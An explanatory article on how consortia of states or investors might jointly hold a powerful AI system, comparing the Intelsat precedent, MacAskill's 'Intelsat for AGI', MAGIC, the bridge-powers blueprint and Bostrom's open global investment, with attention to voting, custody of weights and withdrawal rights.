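# Collective governance of powerful AI systems held by consortia: control, withdrawal and transfer rights

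## What the members of a consortium share when they share an AI system

In AI governance, a consortium is a group of states, companies or other contributors that jointly holds an AI system under agreed rules. Its members may have paid for the system together, trained it together, or bought into it later. They have to agree on who may run, change or stop it, and on what happens when a member wants to leave or transfer its share. Partners in a telescope or a pipeline face much the same questions, but they are harder to settle for AI, mainly because the most valuable part of the system is a file, which people can copy.

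As of December 2026, no group of governments appears to hold a frontier system, one of the most capable models of its day. American companies make the strongest ones (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The nearest case, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), is still a plan. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it on 2 December 2026 to create a laboratory using public computing capacity and private investment (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The seven states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets EU members set up multi-country projects more quickly (OECD, *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)*, 2025). The consortium is to be the shareholder of the non-profit lab, which should start work in the second quarter of 2027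 (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*). The Council of the EU also lists an older EDIC, through which several countries work on language technologies. Elsewhere the joint holders are mostly companies. Japan's Noetra, which is building models for robotics, has 44 investing companies and organisations, and South Korea supports competing domestic consortia (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Project Tapestry, an attempt to build a frontier model through a worldwide consortium, held its first planning workshop in Paris in May 2026, with about 30 participants (AI Alliance, *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, 2026).

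### The parts of an AI system

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and anyone who has all of them and enough computing power can run the model and, with further training, alter it. The code consists of the programs for training and running the model. The training data are the texts, images and measurements from which the model learns. Compute means the chips and data centres that training and running require. Know-how is what the staff have learned, and only partly written down, about which data to leave out, how to rescue a failing training run, and which tests reveal faults.

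These parts usually have different holders. In EFAI the governments are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors in public data centres for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running day and night. Private partners, among them the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, have put their initial commitment at 800 million euros over five years, in a mixture of money, computing time and engineering help. The lab will hire the researchers. The founders are well on the way to agreeing who will contribute what, but nobody has yet fixed the licences for the models and their weights, as Libnanews points out, so it is still undecided who may have them.

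Other projects divide the parts differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* reports that a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and others owns the American Stargate data centres. Noetra's partners could improve a shared model while each manufacturer keeps its raw data inside its own plant. Brookings recommends this arrangement because competing firms can accept it. The chips in Noetra's planned cluster, about 27,500 in total, come from the American company Nvidia, so American law can still apply to them.

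A member needs only the weights and compute to run the current model. To build its successor, it also needs the training code, the data and skilled people. If a member leaves with only the weights, its copy may fall behind within a year or two.

### Why weights are unlike a satellite or a reactor

Anyone with access to an AI system's weights can copy them in the time it takes to move a file, and the copy performs exactly as well as the original. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet, although the training run that produced them may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A shared satellite or reactor cannot be copied this way. If four states own a satellite and one leaves, the satellite stays in orbit and the other three keep using it, and a member that wants a second reactor has to pay for one.

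The owners also cannot recall a copy of the system once they have shared it. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) call this the copy problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Whoever receives a piece of information controls what happens to it, and generally no technical limit stops them from passing it on. Some licences for openly released models let the developer sue a user who breaks the terms, but the paper notes that this does not prevent the misuse, and the developer may never learn of it. A clause that obliges a departing member to delete its copy has the same weakness, because the other members can demand a certificate of deletion but cannot search every disk. A former member that keeps the model and develops it outside the consortium's rules creates a fork.

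The usual remedy is to keep the weights on one set of machines and give members no copies. Members send in requests and receive answers. Bluemke and colleagues hold that this kind of access solves the copy problem, since the owner can enforce rules of use and withdraw access if the model turns out to have harmful capabilities. That seems a little too strong, because a user can train a weaker model on the answers, a technique known as distillation, and so gain part of the capability without access to the weights.

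Hosting also makes members depend on others for access. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Consortium members therefore have to choose between distributing copies, which nobody can recall, and relying on hosted access, which someone else can cut off.

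### The rights that ownership bundles together

Lawyers describe ownership as a bundle of rights. Someone who owns a car outright may drive it, repaint it, leave it in the garage, rent it out or sell it, and seldom has any reason to separate these rights. A consortium has to separate the rights to its AI system because its members will not all get every one.

| Right | What its holder may do | What the holder needs in practice |
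|---|---|---|
| Use | Run the system | Weights and compute, or an account with the host |
| Modification | Retrain the system or change its safeguards | Weights, compute, code and skilled staff |
| Halt | Stop the system | Power over every machine that runs a copy |
| Withdrawal | Leave the consortium, perhaps with part of what it built | Something separable to take away |
| Transfer | Pass a share, a licence or a copy to someone else | For a share, recognition by the other members; for a copy, only the file |
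| Income | Receive part of the revenue | Accounts that the member can inspect |
| Residual control | Decide whatever the agreement does not settle | The last word in the deciding body, and operators who comply |

The right-hand column shows why an agreement can grant a right that its holder cannot exercise. A member needs only one copy of a model to use it, but halting the model means stopping every copy, and a single operator who refuses can prevent that. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) raised this problem early, listing "shareable execution control" among the research directions for a system that answers to several people at once.

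Residual control, the right to decide matters that the agreement does not cover, is the least familiar item and perhaps the most important. Members cannot list in advance everything a model will be able to do. Suppose it proves very good at finding flaws in software, and one member's intelligence service asks for unrestricted use. If the agreement has no clause on this, somebody still has to decide. Economists call agreements with such gaps incomplete contracts, and the gaps will be large because AI changes so quickly.

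### Ownership, votes and custody

Control of a shared AI system can mean legal ownership, voting power or custody. Legal ownership is what a court would recognise. Voting power is a member's ability to affect decisions under the consortium's own rules. Custody is physical or cryptographic possession of the weights, or of the machines that run them.

A party can have one of these without the others. Albania's government owns about 0.08 per cent of the American company Thinking Machines Lab, a stake worth about $10 million, according to a newsletter from EAIF (2026). This gives it almost no influence. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that governments take small non-voting stakes, which would bring them income and let others run the firm. In EFAI, the public consortium will own the lab, but the lab will choose the projects and divide the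 computing time among them. In June 2026, Anthropic had title to its models and possession of them but still had to withdraw them, because it operates under the law of a host state, the state whose law and force reach the developer or its data centres.

Custody deserves more attention than discussions of shares and seats tend to give it. A vote to stop a model has no effect until the people who run the machines carry it out. Members who distrust one another might leave the weights with a neutral keeper, but that keeper would then be best placed to misuse the weights. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. They also point to an older device, the safe-deposit box with several keys. Its cryptographic counterpart is a threshold scheme, which requires at least an agreed number of key holders, in any combination, to act together.

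For a running example, take four members, A, B, C and D, who have trained one model together. A has 45 per cent of the votes, B has 25, C has 20 and D has 10.

### Why groups pool at all

Joint control is slow and tends to cause disputes, so members need a good reason to accept it. The most common reason is cost. Brookings reports that American private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025, and that five American technology companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about three quarters of the world's AI compute, which helps create barriers that no mid-sized economy can overcome alone.

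Cost is a good argument against such economies going it alone, but a weaker argument that several could succeed together. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort, even one confined to industrial and physical AI, would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national instruments can supply tens of billions. EFAI starts with resources worth a little over one billion euros. Developers in China also give away the weights of models close to the frontier, which makes it harder to justify paying for another general-purpose model.

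Since the summer of 2026, access has become the more pressing motive. Winter-Levy and his co-authors recount that Anthropic extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the American order cut foreigners off. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) argues for a multinational partnership, citing how Europe gained and then lost access that June. In December, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen complained that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year (*8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

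*The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) sets out the starkest version of the argument. If the best systems confer a decisive economic and military lead, and the United States is too volatile to rely on, then a country either owns a frontier system or is at the mercy of those who do. Leicht accepts the logic but says he has disputed the premises, since models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough and bilateral deals with Washington may hold. *Capability club*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), makes a milder version of the argument. It recommends that middle powers share the cost of frontier models and open their data centres to one another in return for payment and reciprocal access. Both versions work only if the shared machines are beyond the reach of the state that the members worry about, which is hard to arrange, as Noetra's Nvidia chips show.

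Some groups share control of an AI system because no member would trust another to hold it alone. Bluemke and colleagues give the example of the public and a profit-seeking company, which may want different things from the same model. A firm might even invite an outsider to share control to prove that it follows a law or norm, since the outsider could then see how and when the model runs. But this distrust also makes the terms of sharing hard to agree on. According to Brookings, European governments already compete over where the compute will be located, whose company will lead, who will pay and whose data will be used.

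Legitimacy is the motive that members state least often. Kalash argues that the large AI firms have lost public confidence, and that a limited public stake would let them claim to return some value to society. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the American government a 5 per cent stake. A stake without votes would give citizens a share of the proceeds but no say over the system, so it would address complaints about concentrated wealth much better than complaints about unelected executives. Governments also seek standing. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said that membership of EFAI would also bring his country into the talks on the future of European AI, as reported in Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*.

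### The main views on who should hold such a system

Some writers would hand a powerful AI system to a treaty organisation of governments, as states once did with communications satellites through Intelsat. The long-standing idea of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, is similar. Others prefer company law, under which contributors buy shares and exercise control through a board and contracts. The international public-private lab that Public AI (2025) presents as an "Airbus for AI" could take that form. A more technical proposal is to train and run the model in pieces, so that no participant ever has all the compatible weights and nobody can leave with a working copy. Another design lets each contributor keep a separable part of the model and take it back on leaving. Critics of all these arrangements think a powerful AI system should not have joint holders.

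## Governments holding AI through a treaty organisation

States have long owned expensive property together through treaty organisations. The members fund the organisation and make it the legal owner, so that no member may dispose of the property alone. Several writers propose the same arrangement for powerful AI. A founding group of governments would finance a system, own it through such an organisation, and vote on its use in proportion to their shares.

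Part of the case for a treaty organisation is that it makes governments owners of the AI rather than customers. A government that rents a frontier model can lose access overnight, as foreign users of Anthropic's models did in June 2026, whereas a co-owner has a vote and a claim that other governments have recognised in a treaty. A treaty also binds the governments that control export-control offices, police and armies, which a contract between companies does not. Voting by share gives the richest member a reason to join, since the United States would be unlikely to place its best AI under a body in which it had the same vote as Luxembourg. Its allies would be unlikely to pay for a body in which they could never block a decision, so a list of decisions that the largest member cannot make without allies gives them a reason to join too.

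In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks a coalition of democracies could develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) more safely than one country alone. He defines AGI as a system that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. If one country develops it alone, its leader may gain the means to become a dictator. In a coalition, each member fears losing power to the others and will insist on checks. Few leaders of democracies want absolute power, so trusting a group of them is also safer than trusting whoever leads the country that is ahead. A coalition with no close rival could also slow down when its systems became dangerous, and MacAskill thinks a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable.

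### Intelsat as a precedent

Most of the evidence comes from Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Rose Hadshar describes its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They proposed a moon landing and a global satellite system, and he announced both in May.

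The United States could have built a global satellite communications system alone, since it led the field and no ally was pressing it to share. The telephone company AT&T had already told regulators that it planned a global network. Officials disliked that plan because they wanted to win over the developing world, while AT&T would have concentrated on the busy routes between rich countries and used a type of satellite that needed expensive ground stations. In 1962 Congress therefore created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with three presidential appointees among its fifteen directors, to build the system with other nations.

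American diplomats kept the talks away from the United Nations, where they expected Soviet delay and demands for one vote per country. They negotiated with the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc, and brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and settled for the best terms they could get. The parties reached an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress acted. The first satellite flew in April 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

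### The voting terms of 1964

Under the interim agreement, each signatory had a single quota that set its share of the costs, ownership, votes and income. A signatory could be a government or a telecommunications body that the government named. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American quota.

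Hadshar gives the United States' original quota as 60.1 per cent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5, but these numbers are inconsistent. When new members joined, the founders' quotas shrank in proportion, and the newcomers together could hold at most 17 per cent, so each founder kept at least 83 per cent of its original quota. For the United States, 60.1 × 0.83 is 49.9, which is less than half. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gives the quota as 61.0 per cent, and 61.0 × 0.83 is 50.6. The 60.1 is probably 61.0 with two digits swapped. The cap on newcomers existed to protect the American majority, and it would not have done so with a quota of 60.1 per cent.

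The members' committee had to try for unanimity. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary business. The United States had 61 of the 100 votes at the opening quotas, so it could decide such business alone if there was a quorum, which required members with another 8.5 votes to attend. Fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges for use and the financial terms for new members, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in all. The other eighteen signatories had only 39 votes between them, so they could not pass any of these without the United States. The United States also needed some European votes, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 together.

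During the first phases of the system, the extra requirement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5 if the committee had not settled the type of satellite, a budget item, a contract or a launch within sixty days. The drafters seem to have chosen 8.5 deliberately, since Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that many votes, while Britain alone held 8.4, just too few to carry a decision with the Americans. The Europeans, with 30.5 votes, could delay such a decision for two months but could not stop it.

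Under the same rule, the four members A, B, C and D, with 45, 25, 20 and 10 per cent of the votes, would need 57.5 per cent to pass an important decision. A could pass one with either B or C, but not with D alone. B, C and D together hold 55 per cent, so they could not pass one without A.

It is unclear how much these rules restrained the United States, because members made most decisions unanimously. The United States also had power beyond its vote. COMSAT, which cast that vote, managed the whole system, and the US government controlled the launchers the system depended on. From 1965, a presidential directive barred communications satellites outside Intelsat from being launched from American soil, so an ally that lost a vote had few alternatives.

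The members expected to spend $200 million on the system. If it cost more, no member had to pay a share of the excess, but the others could pay that share instead, and the quotas changed accordingly. A member that declined to pay extra thus stayed in with less voting weight. A member that fell three months behind on what it already owed lost its rights until it paid, and the committee could treat it as having left. Satellites cost roughly what the planners expected, or at worst a small multiple of it, whereas the cost of leading AI models has been growing several-fold every few years. Under the 1964 rule, votes in an AI consortium could therefore shift quickly to the members that could afford the next training run.

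### The permanent terms and the end of Intelsat

The Europeans had accepted American control on the condition, written into the interim agreement, that the United States would call a conference on permanent terms. The new arrangements had to be open to every member state of the International Telecommunication Union and give all who joined a chance to contribute to general policy. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans gained by waiting, while the Americans tried to prolong the interim period. The conference opened in February 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date.

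The new terms reduced American power substantially. Under INTELSAT's permanent agreement, no member of the board of governors could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much its country used the satellites. An assembly of the governments and a meeting of the signatories sat above the board. In both, each member had one vote, and decisions on matters of substance needed a two-thirds majority. COMSAT gave up its management role after a transition that ended in 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

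According to a note in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the new treaty needed the acceptance of two thirds of the interim members, and these had to hold at least two thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could have blocked the treaty. Hadshar's explanation for its acceptance is that it cared most about the early choices, above all the type of satellite, and had already got its way on those.

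Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted for more than a decade. Domestic satellites began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. In 1984 President Reagan also allowed American companies to compete with it. After the Cold War, the US government had less reason to use satellites to win over developing countries, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

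Hadshar calls Intelsat a proof of concept, and it is a strong one in that a country with a commanding lead in a strategic technology chose joint ownership, set it up within two years, and later gave up votes it could have kept. But the United States wanted goodwill abroad, which it could not get by acting alone, and it needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and to build, or at least allow, ground stations. A data centre in Texas can serve the world without ground stations in other countries. Those who want a similar arrangement for AI have to find some other reason for the United States to need partners.

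### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill has written the most detailed proposal for governments to hold AI through a treaty organisation, including a treaty draft in plain English. He presents it as work in progress that is "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and he does not currently plan to continue this line of research. The United States would run the project from day to day. The core idea, according to Forethought's overview, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries "meaningful influence over only a relatively small number of decisions".

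The organisation would have nine founding members. Five are in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. Taiwan is even more important for chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group in the hope that China might then join later. Other countries and very large companies could also buy in.

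The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. All countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half by population. Non-founders could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, which would help finance successive training runs. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would receive profits but no votes. The United States would therefore have a majority of the votes but less than two thirds.

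A simple majority would settle ordinary questions. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes, and in MacAskill's outline the agreement of two thirds of the founders as well, although his treaty draft leaves out that second condition. He counts these as major:

- which company develops the AI
- limits on the values and loyalties that developers may train into it
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
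- whether to hand the intellectual property to a private company
- whether to exclude a willing new member, and which outsiders are in good standing
- enforcement, and changes to the treaty

Under the 1964 list, the Europeans had a say over budgets and the charges for using the satellites. MacAskill's list covers neither, nor does it cover the decision to start or stop a training run. The founders would have to agree by supermajority on a safety policy governing development, and they could include conditions for stopping in it. If the policy did not cover the decision, the United States would make it, because it would hold the majority.

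The organisation would own the models and all the intellectual property. Members would have shares in the organisation but no direct title to the weights, which should make it harder for anyone to claim a copy. In 1964, the signatories had owned the satellites directly, in undivided shares, so none owned a particular satellite. The draft has no clause on leaving. Half of the computing power would be on American territory and half in other founding countries. Every founder would have kill switches, and the weights would be kept in encrypted parts. These measures are meant to prevent the Americans from simply taking over the system.

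Members would promise not to train models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure a training run, unless the organisation approved. Countries that stayed outside but kept to the same limit would receive cheap but restricted access, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that exceeded the limit would lose all AI-related trade. The arrangement would be interim, as in 1964, and members would have to replace it with a permanent one within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

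MacAskill argues that the United States would have reasons to agree, since it would gain shared costs, access to foreign researchers and priority access to chips. He thinks other countries could also apply pressure, for instance by withholding the machines that chipmakers need or by threatening to supply China instead. He concedes that many such threats look far-fetched today, but replies that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was near. That reply is fair, but it narrows his claim that the project is feasible. He thinks the project is more likely if American leaders expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, but he also thinks these leaders are more likely to regard AI as something on the scale of electricity.

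### One project for the world, or one without the superpowers

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty organisation mainly to prevent anyone from losing control of an advanced AI system. One secure institution would have the exclusive right to build such systems, with a moratorium everywhere else. The proposal would ban training runs above a threshold, for which it suggests 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Member states would make cloud companies block larger runs, check one another's enforcement, track advanced chips, and cut off supplies to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal and argues that the global cap on computing power would free the institution's researchers from a race.

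Inside MAGIC, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for provably safe designs that can do the same things. They would move to more capable models slowly, and only after finding such designs. If they could not prove that any design was safe, they would stop and wait. The first products would be scientific results, such as new medicines, which the organisation could give to every member at little extra cost.

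Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in their proposal. Computing power may become a poor measure of capability as algorithms improve, in which case they would lower their compute limit. A single centre may do worse research than many competing ones, so they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Wide membership also makes secrets harder to keep, and they suggest that many states could join the moratorium while few take part in the most advanced research. They do not discuss whether governments would accept the moratorium, and acceptance has become harder to secure since they wrote. Their limit would now forbid training runs that many companies treat as routine, and MacAskill's, proposed less than three years later, is a thousand times higher.

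The blueprint from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 28 others, addresses the risk of dependence instead. It is meant for "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and some computing power but cannot keep up with the United States and China alone. If such a country relies on American or Chinese models, the suppliers can copy its data, raise the price or cut it off, but without those models it falls behind in its economy and defence. The blueprint concludes that these countries should build frontier models together.

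The paper's economic argument is sound but limited. The cost of using a model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use, but the cost of training is the same whether one country uses the model or thirty do. The paper estimates that a leading training run may cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the machines for it about $20.6 billion, though it warns that such projections are unreliable. It also finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

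By the blueprint's own count, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. Europe plans five large data centres with at least 100,000 chips each, which would greatly increase its computing power if they opened on time. The blueprint also cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier with much less money. But it proposes spending tens of billions on infrastructure, far less than Brookings thinks a credible joint effort would cost.

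The blueprint argues against bridge powers relying on free models from abroad, because licences can forbid military or commercial use and security agencies will probably stop the release of open models once these become dangerous enough. Open models would then fall further behind. The size of the lag at the time of writing is unclear, as the blueprint puts it at more than six months in one passage and at three months, for certain capabilities, in another.

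The blueprint covers control in much less detail than MacAskill's draft. It proposes that governments supervise the laboratory and appointed managers run it with little interference. It leaves the voting rules to the founders, who would also decide whether members get licences to the models or access through a central operator, or whether the models are released openly. The notes acknowledge that the necessary chips are in practice American, so a consortium that wants independence from Washington would still have to start by buying American chips.

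| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | Bridge powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders led by the United States; others may buy in | Open to all states | States outside the United States and China |
| Training elsewhere | Needs approval above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Banned above a threshold, at first 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Continues in competition |
| Location | Half the compute in the United States, half in other founding countries | One secure site in a neutral country, or a few linked laboratories | A few core sites in member countries |
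| Main purpose | To keep any one country from controlling AGI | To prevent loss of control | To avoid dependence |

### How far the comparison with satellites carries

One of the main differences Hadshar lists between satellites and AGI helps her case. The United States needed little foreign technology for its satellites, but for advanced AI it relies on the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan and on ASML in the Netherlands, whose machines nobody can currently replace. Some allies therefore have something Washington needs, which may substitute for the ground stations of the 1960s. This may also slow the talks, since Intelsat came together quickly partly because the Europeans were too weak to hold out for more. The allies could also lose this leverage, as she notes, if the United States builds its own chip industry or buys enough chips before the talks begin.

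The military value of AI is a bigger obstacle. The armed forces built separate satellite systems for secret traffic, so Intelsat could remain a civilian body. The 1964 terms let members use inventions from jointly financed contracts without paying royalties, but the Americans kept launchers out of the agreement because a rocket that lifts a satellite can also carry a nuclear warhead. It is difficult to see how to separate out the sensitive parts of a general-purpose model, because the same weights can be used to help a hospital or to look for flaws in an enemy's software.

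Hadshar replies that the project could limit its membership to the Five Eyes countries, which already share secrets, or give full technical access to a small group of founders and less to everyone else. States might also be readier to share AI if it made monitoring how members use a model easier, or if it favoured defence over attack, though she acknowledges that both possibilities are speculative. The first reply is good, but it applies only in part to MacAskill's version, in which four of the nine founders are outside the Five Eyes. He needs those four because their chips give the project leverage, but including them makes it harder to keep secrets.

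The analogy with Intelsat is also weaker because AI systems can be copied. Intelsat gave its members technical data as well as service. It could do so safely because a country with the drawings for a satellite still had to build it and find a rocket, and Europe had no Ariane launcher until 1979. An AI consortium that shared as much would give each member a finished, working system. MacAskill proposes sharing less than Intelsat did, giving members only parts of the weights, and imposing very strict security on the whole project. He admits that having more participants could make secrets harder to protect than in a purely American project. However, a country that has a vote and a share of the profits has less reason to build a rival system or steal one. Some spread of the technology is also useful if the main fear is that one government will have all of it.

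Intelsat's admirers most want to keep its interim term, but this feature perhaps transfers least well to AI. The Americans promised to renegotiate when everyone expected their lead to shrink, and it did. Hadshar notes that if the American advantage in AI grows with time, Washington may be less willing to make such a promise. Even if it does, under MacAskill's timetable the members might negotiate the permanent terms up to five years after AGI exists. If AGI brings the advantages he expects, the leading country could need its partners least in those years. The 1964 treaty also stayed in force until its successor replaced it, so a country that liked the interim terms could gain by stalling. MacAskill's fixed deadline improves on this, but his draft does not provide for what happens if the members miss it.

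Finally, governments in the 1960s had paid for much of the research on satellites and had long treated telephone networks as their business. AT&T had a plan and some of the best technology, but Congress created COMSAT before the company had built the global system. Today private companies develop the leading models and own almost all of the chips. Hadshar expects governments to become more involved because of the cost, the energy needs, the military importance and the risks, but she does not claim to know when. MacAskill would win the companies over with contracts and with public money for training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. He estimates that the largest run may cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, so the governments would have to act soon and raise more than any treaty organisation ever has. They would also be buying from companies that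 have their own shareholders, boards and ownership rules.

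## Investors holding AI through companies

Governments could also leave powerful AI with the companies that build it and buy shares in those companies, alongside pension funds, charities and private individuals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes this model, open global investment (OGI), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Investors from all over the world would own the companies developing AGI, and each company's host state would regulate it.

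The best argument for OGI is that much of it already exists. Investors in many countries can buy shares in Alphabet today, and private capital already pays for the largest training runs, whereas governments might need years to negotiate a treaty organisation and would then have to fund it. Courts have long experience with shares and boards, so investors know roughly what to expect. The people who own and run today's AI companies would fight nationalisation but could accept more shareholders. A foreign government that owned part of the leading company would also gain from its success, so it would have slightly less reason to race against the company or sabotage it.

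Bostrom calls the OGI model "very imperfect" and intends it mainly for the years before full superintelligence. He does not expect share ownership to make America's rivals give up their own projects. He argues only that OGI compares well with the realistic alternatives.

### The five elements

The first element of OGI is wide international shareholding. In Bostrom's fullest example, an American "AGI Corp" lists on a stock exchange through an initial public offering designed to spread ownership widely. Rival states and their citizens may also buy shares, perhaps up to a limit such as 20 per cent per country. The second is protection against expropriation, in which a government takes the company or its profits from the owners, openly or gradually.

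Third, the company would have stricter internal governance than large listed companies usually do. Its board would meet more often and have its own resources for oversight. The company might be a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Ideally, charities with a duty to all of humanity would hold a significant part of the shares.

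Fourth, the host state sets the rules for developing and releasing AI. It can ban a product it considers unsafe, stop work on more advanced models until the company meets a standard, and vet technical staff to prevent espionage. Since AI may change faster than officials can draft regulations, Bostrom suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials working inside the company or, at the extreme, a public-private partnership. Fifth, governments can add any international agreements they manage to reach, such as a common framework for responsible AI.

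Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one such company or several. A single company with a long lead could pause to test its safeguards without being overtaken. The host government could help create one by refusing licences to everyone else, or by waiving competition law while the company bought its rivals. But a company that owed its monopoly to a government would struggle to defy it, so although a single company could most easily be cautious, its owners would also be the most exposed to the government.

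### Comparison with the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

Some writers want a "Manhattan Project for AGI", which the US government would run itself, as it ran the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Bostrom objects that the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who live outside the United States would have no stake in it. Americans might have little say either. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the original project, and Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until President Roosevelt had died. A company operates more in the open and does not need a huge public budget.

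A "CERN for AGI", run jointly by many governments, would be fairer between countries, and Bostrom accepts that the great powers might find it more agreeable. But he doubts that it could keep secrets. An AI laboratory would have to guard its models and research from theft, which is not much of a worry in fundamental physics, and its staff would come from all over the world, some of them perhaps under diplomatic protection. He also thinks such a project might be slow to set up and unable to keep up with a company.

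Intelsat is closer to OGI because its members also invested and voted by share. The main difference is that OGI admits private investors. Bostrom thinks this makes seizure less likely because influential people in the host country would lose their own money. Multinationals that build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors for the same reason.

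He grants that an official partnership of governments, as in the Intelsat model, may seem a more legitimate way to lead humanity into a new era than a company based in a foreign country. Its members would also be more likely to keep their profits free of American tax, whereas under OGI the host state would collect most of the tax on the company. None of these arrangements would prevent rival projects without further agreements or restrictions.

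### What a share gives its holder

A share in AGI Corp would give its holder part of the profits, a vote in electing directors, and the right to sell the share, within whatever limits the company or the host state set. It would give no custody of the weights and no direct say over how anyone uses the model. A ministry that owned 5 per cent of the company and wanted to run the model would have to buy access like other customers, or negotiate a separate contract, as Microsoft did with OpenAI.

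| Right | Shareholders | Company | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | None, except as customers | Chooses its customers, prices and terms | Can forbid sales and put its own orders first |
| Modification | None | Retrains the model | Can set safety standards |
| Halt | Can elect directors who favour it | Can switch off the machines it controls | Can order it |
| Withdrawal and transfer | Can sell their shares, but take no part of the model | Can license or sell the model | Can block foreign buyers |
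| Income | Dividends and any rise in the share price | Decides how much to pay out | Taxes |
| Residual control | Elect the board | The board decides | Can change the law |

Suppose A, B, C and D own 45, 25, 20 and 10 per cent of the company, with one vote per share. B, C and D together hold 55 per cent, so they could elect a board against A's wishes. But if A is the host state, it can forbid the company to serve the other three, and the shareholders cannot overrule it by a vote.

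Foreign governments would have some influence besides their votes. They could bar the company from operating in their territory unless it obeyed their laws, put diplomatic pressure on the host state, or sue in American courts if a public benefit corporation neglected its mission. These powers may help a large market such as the European Union, but they would help a small country much less if it needs the model more than the company needs its business.

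### The double veto

Under OGI, a dangerous release would need the consent of both the company and the host state, whereas in a Manhattan Project the government would decide alone. The company can decline to build or sell something, and the state can forbid it. Bostrom calls this a "dual veto" and thinks it may make extreme concentrations of power less likely.

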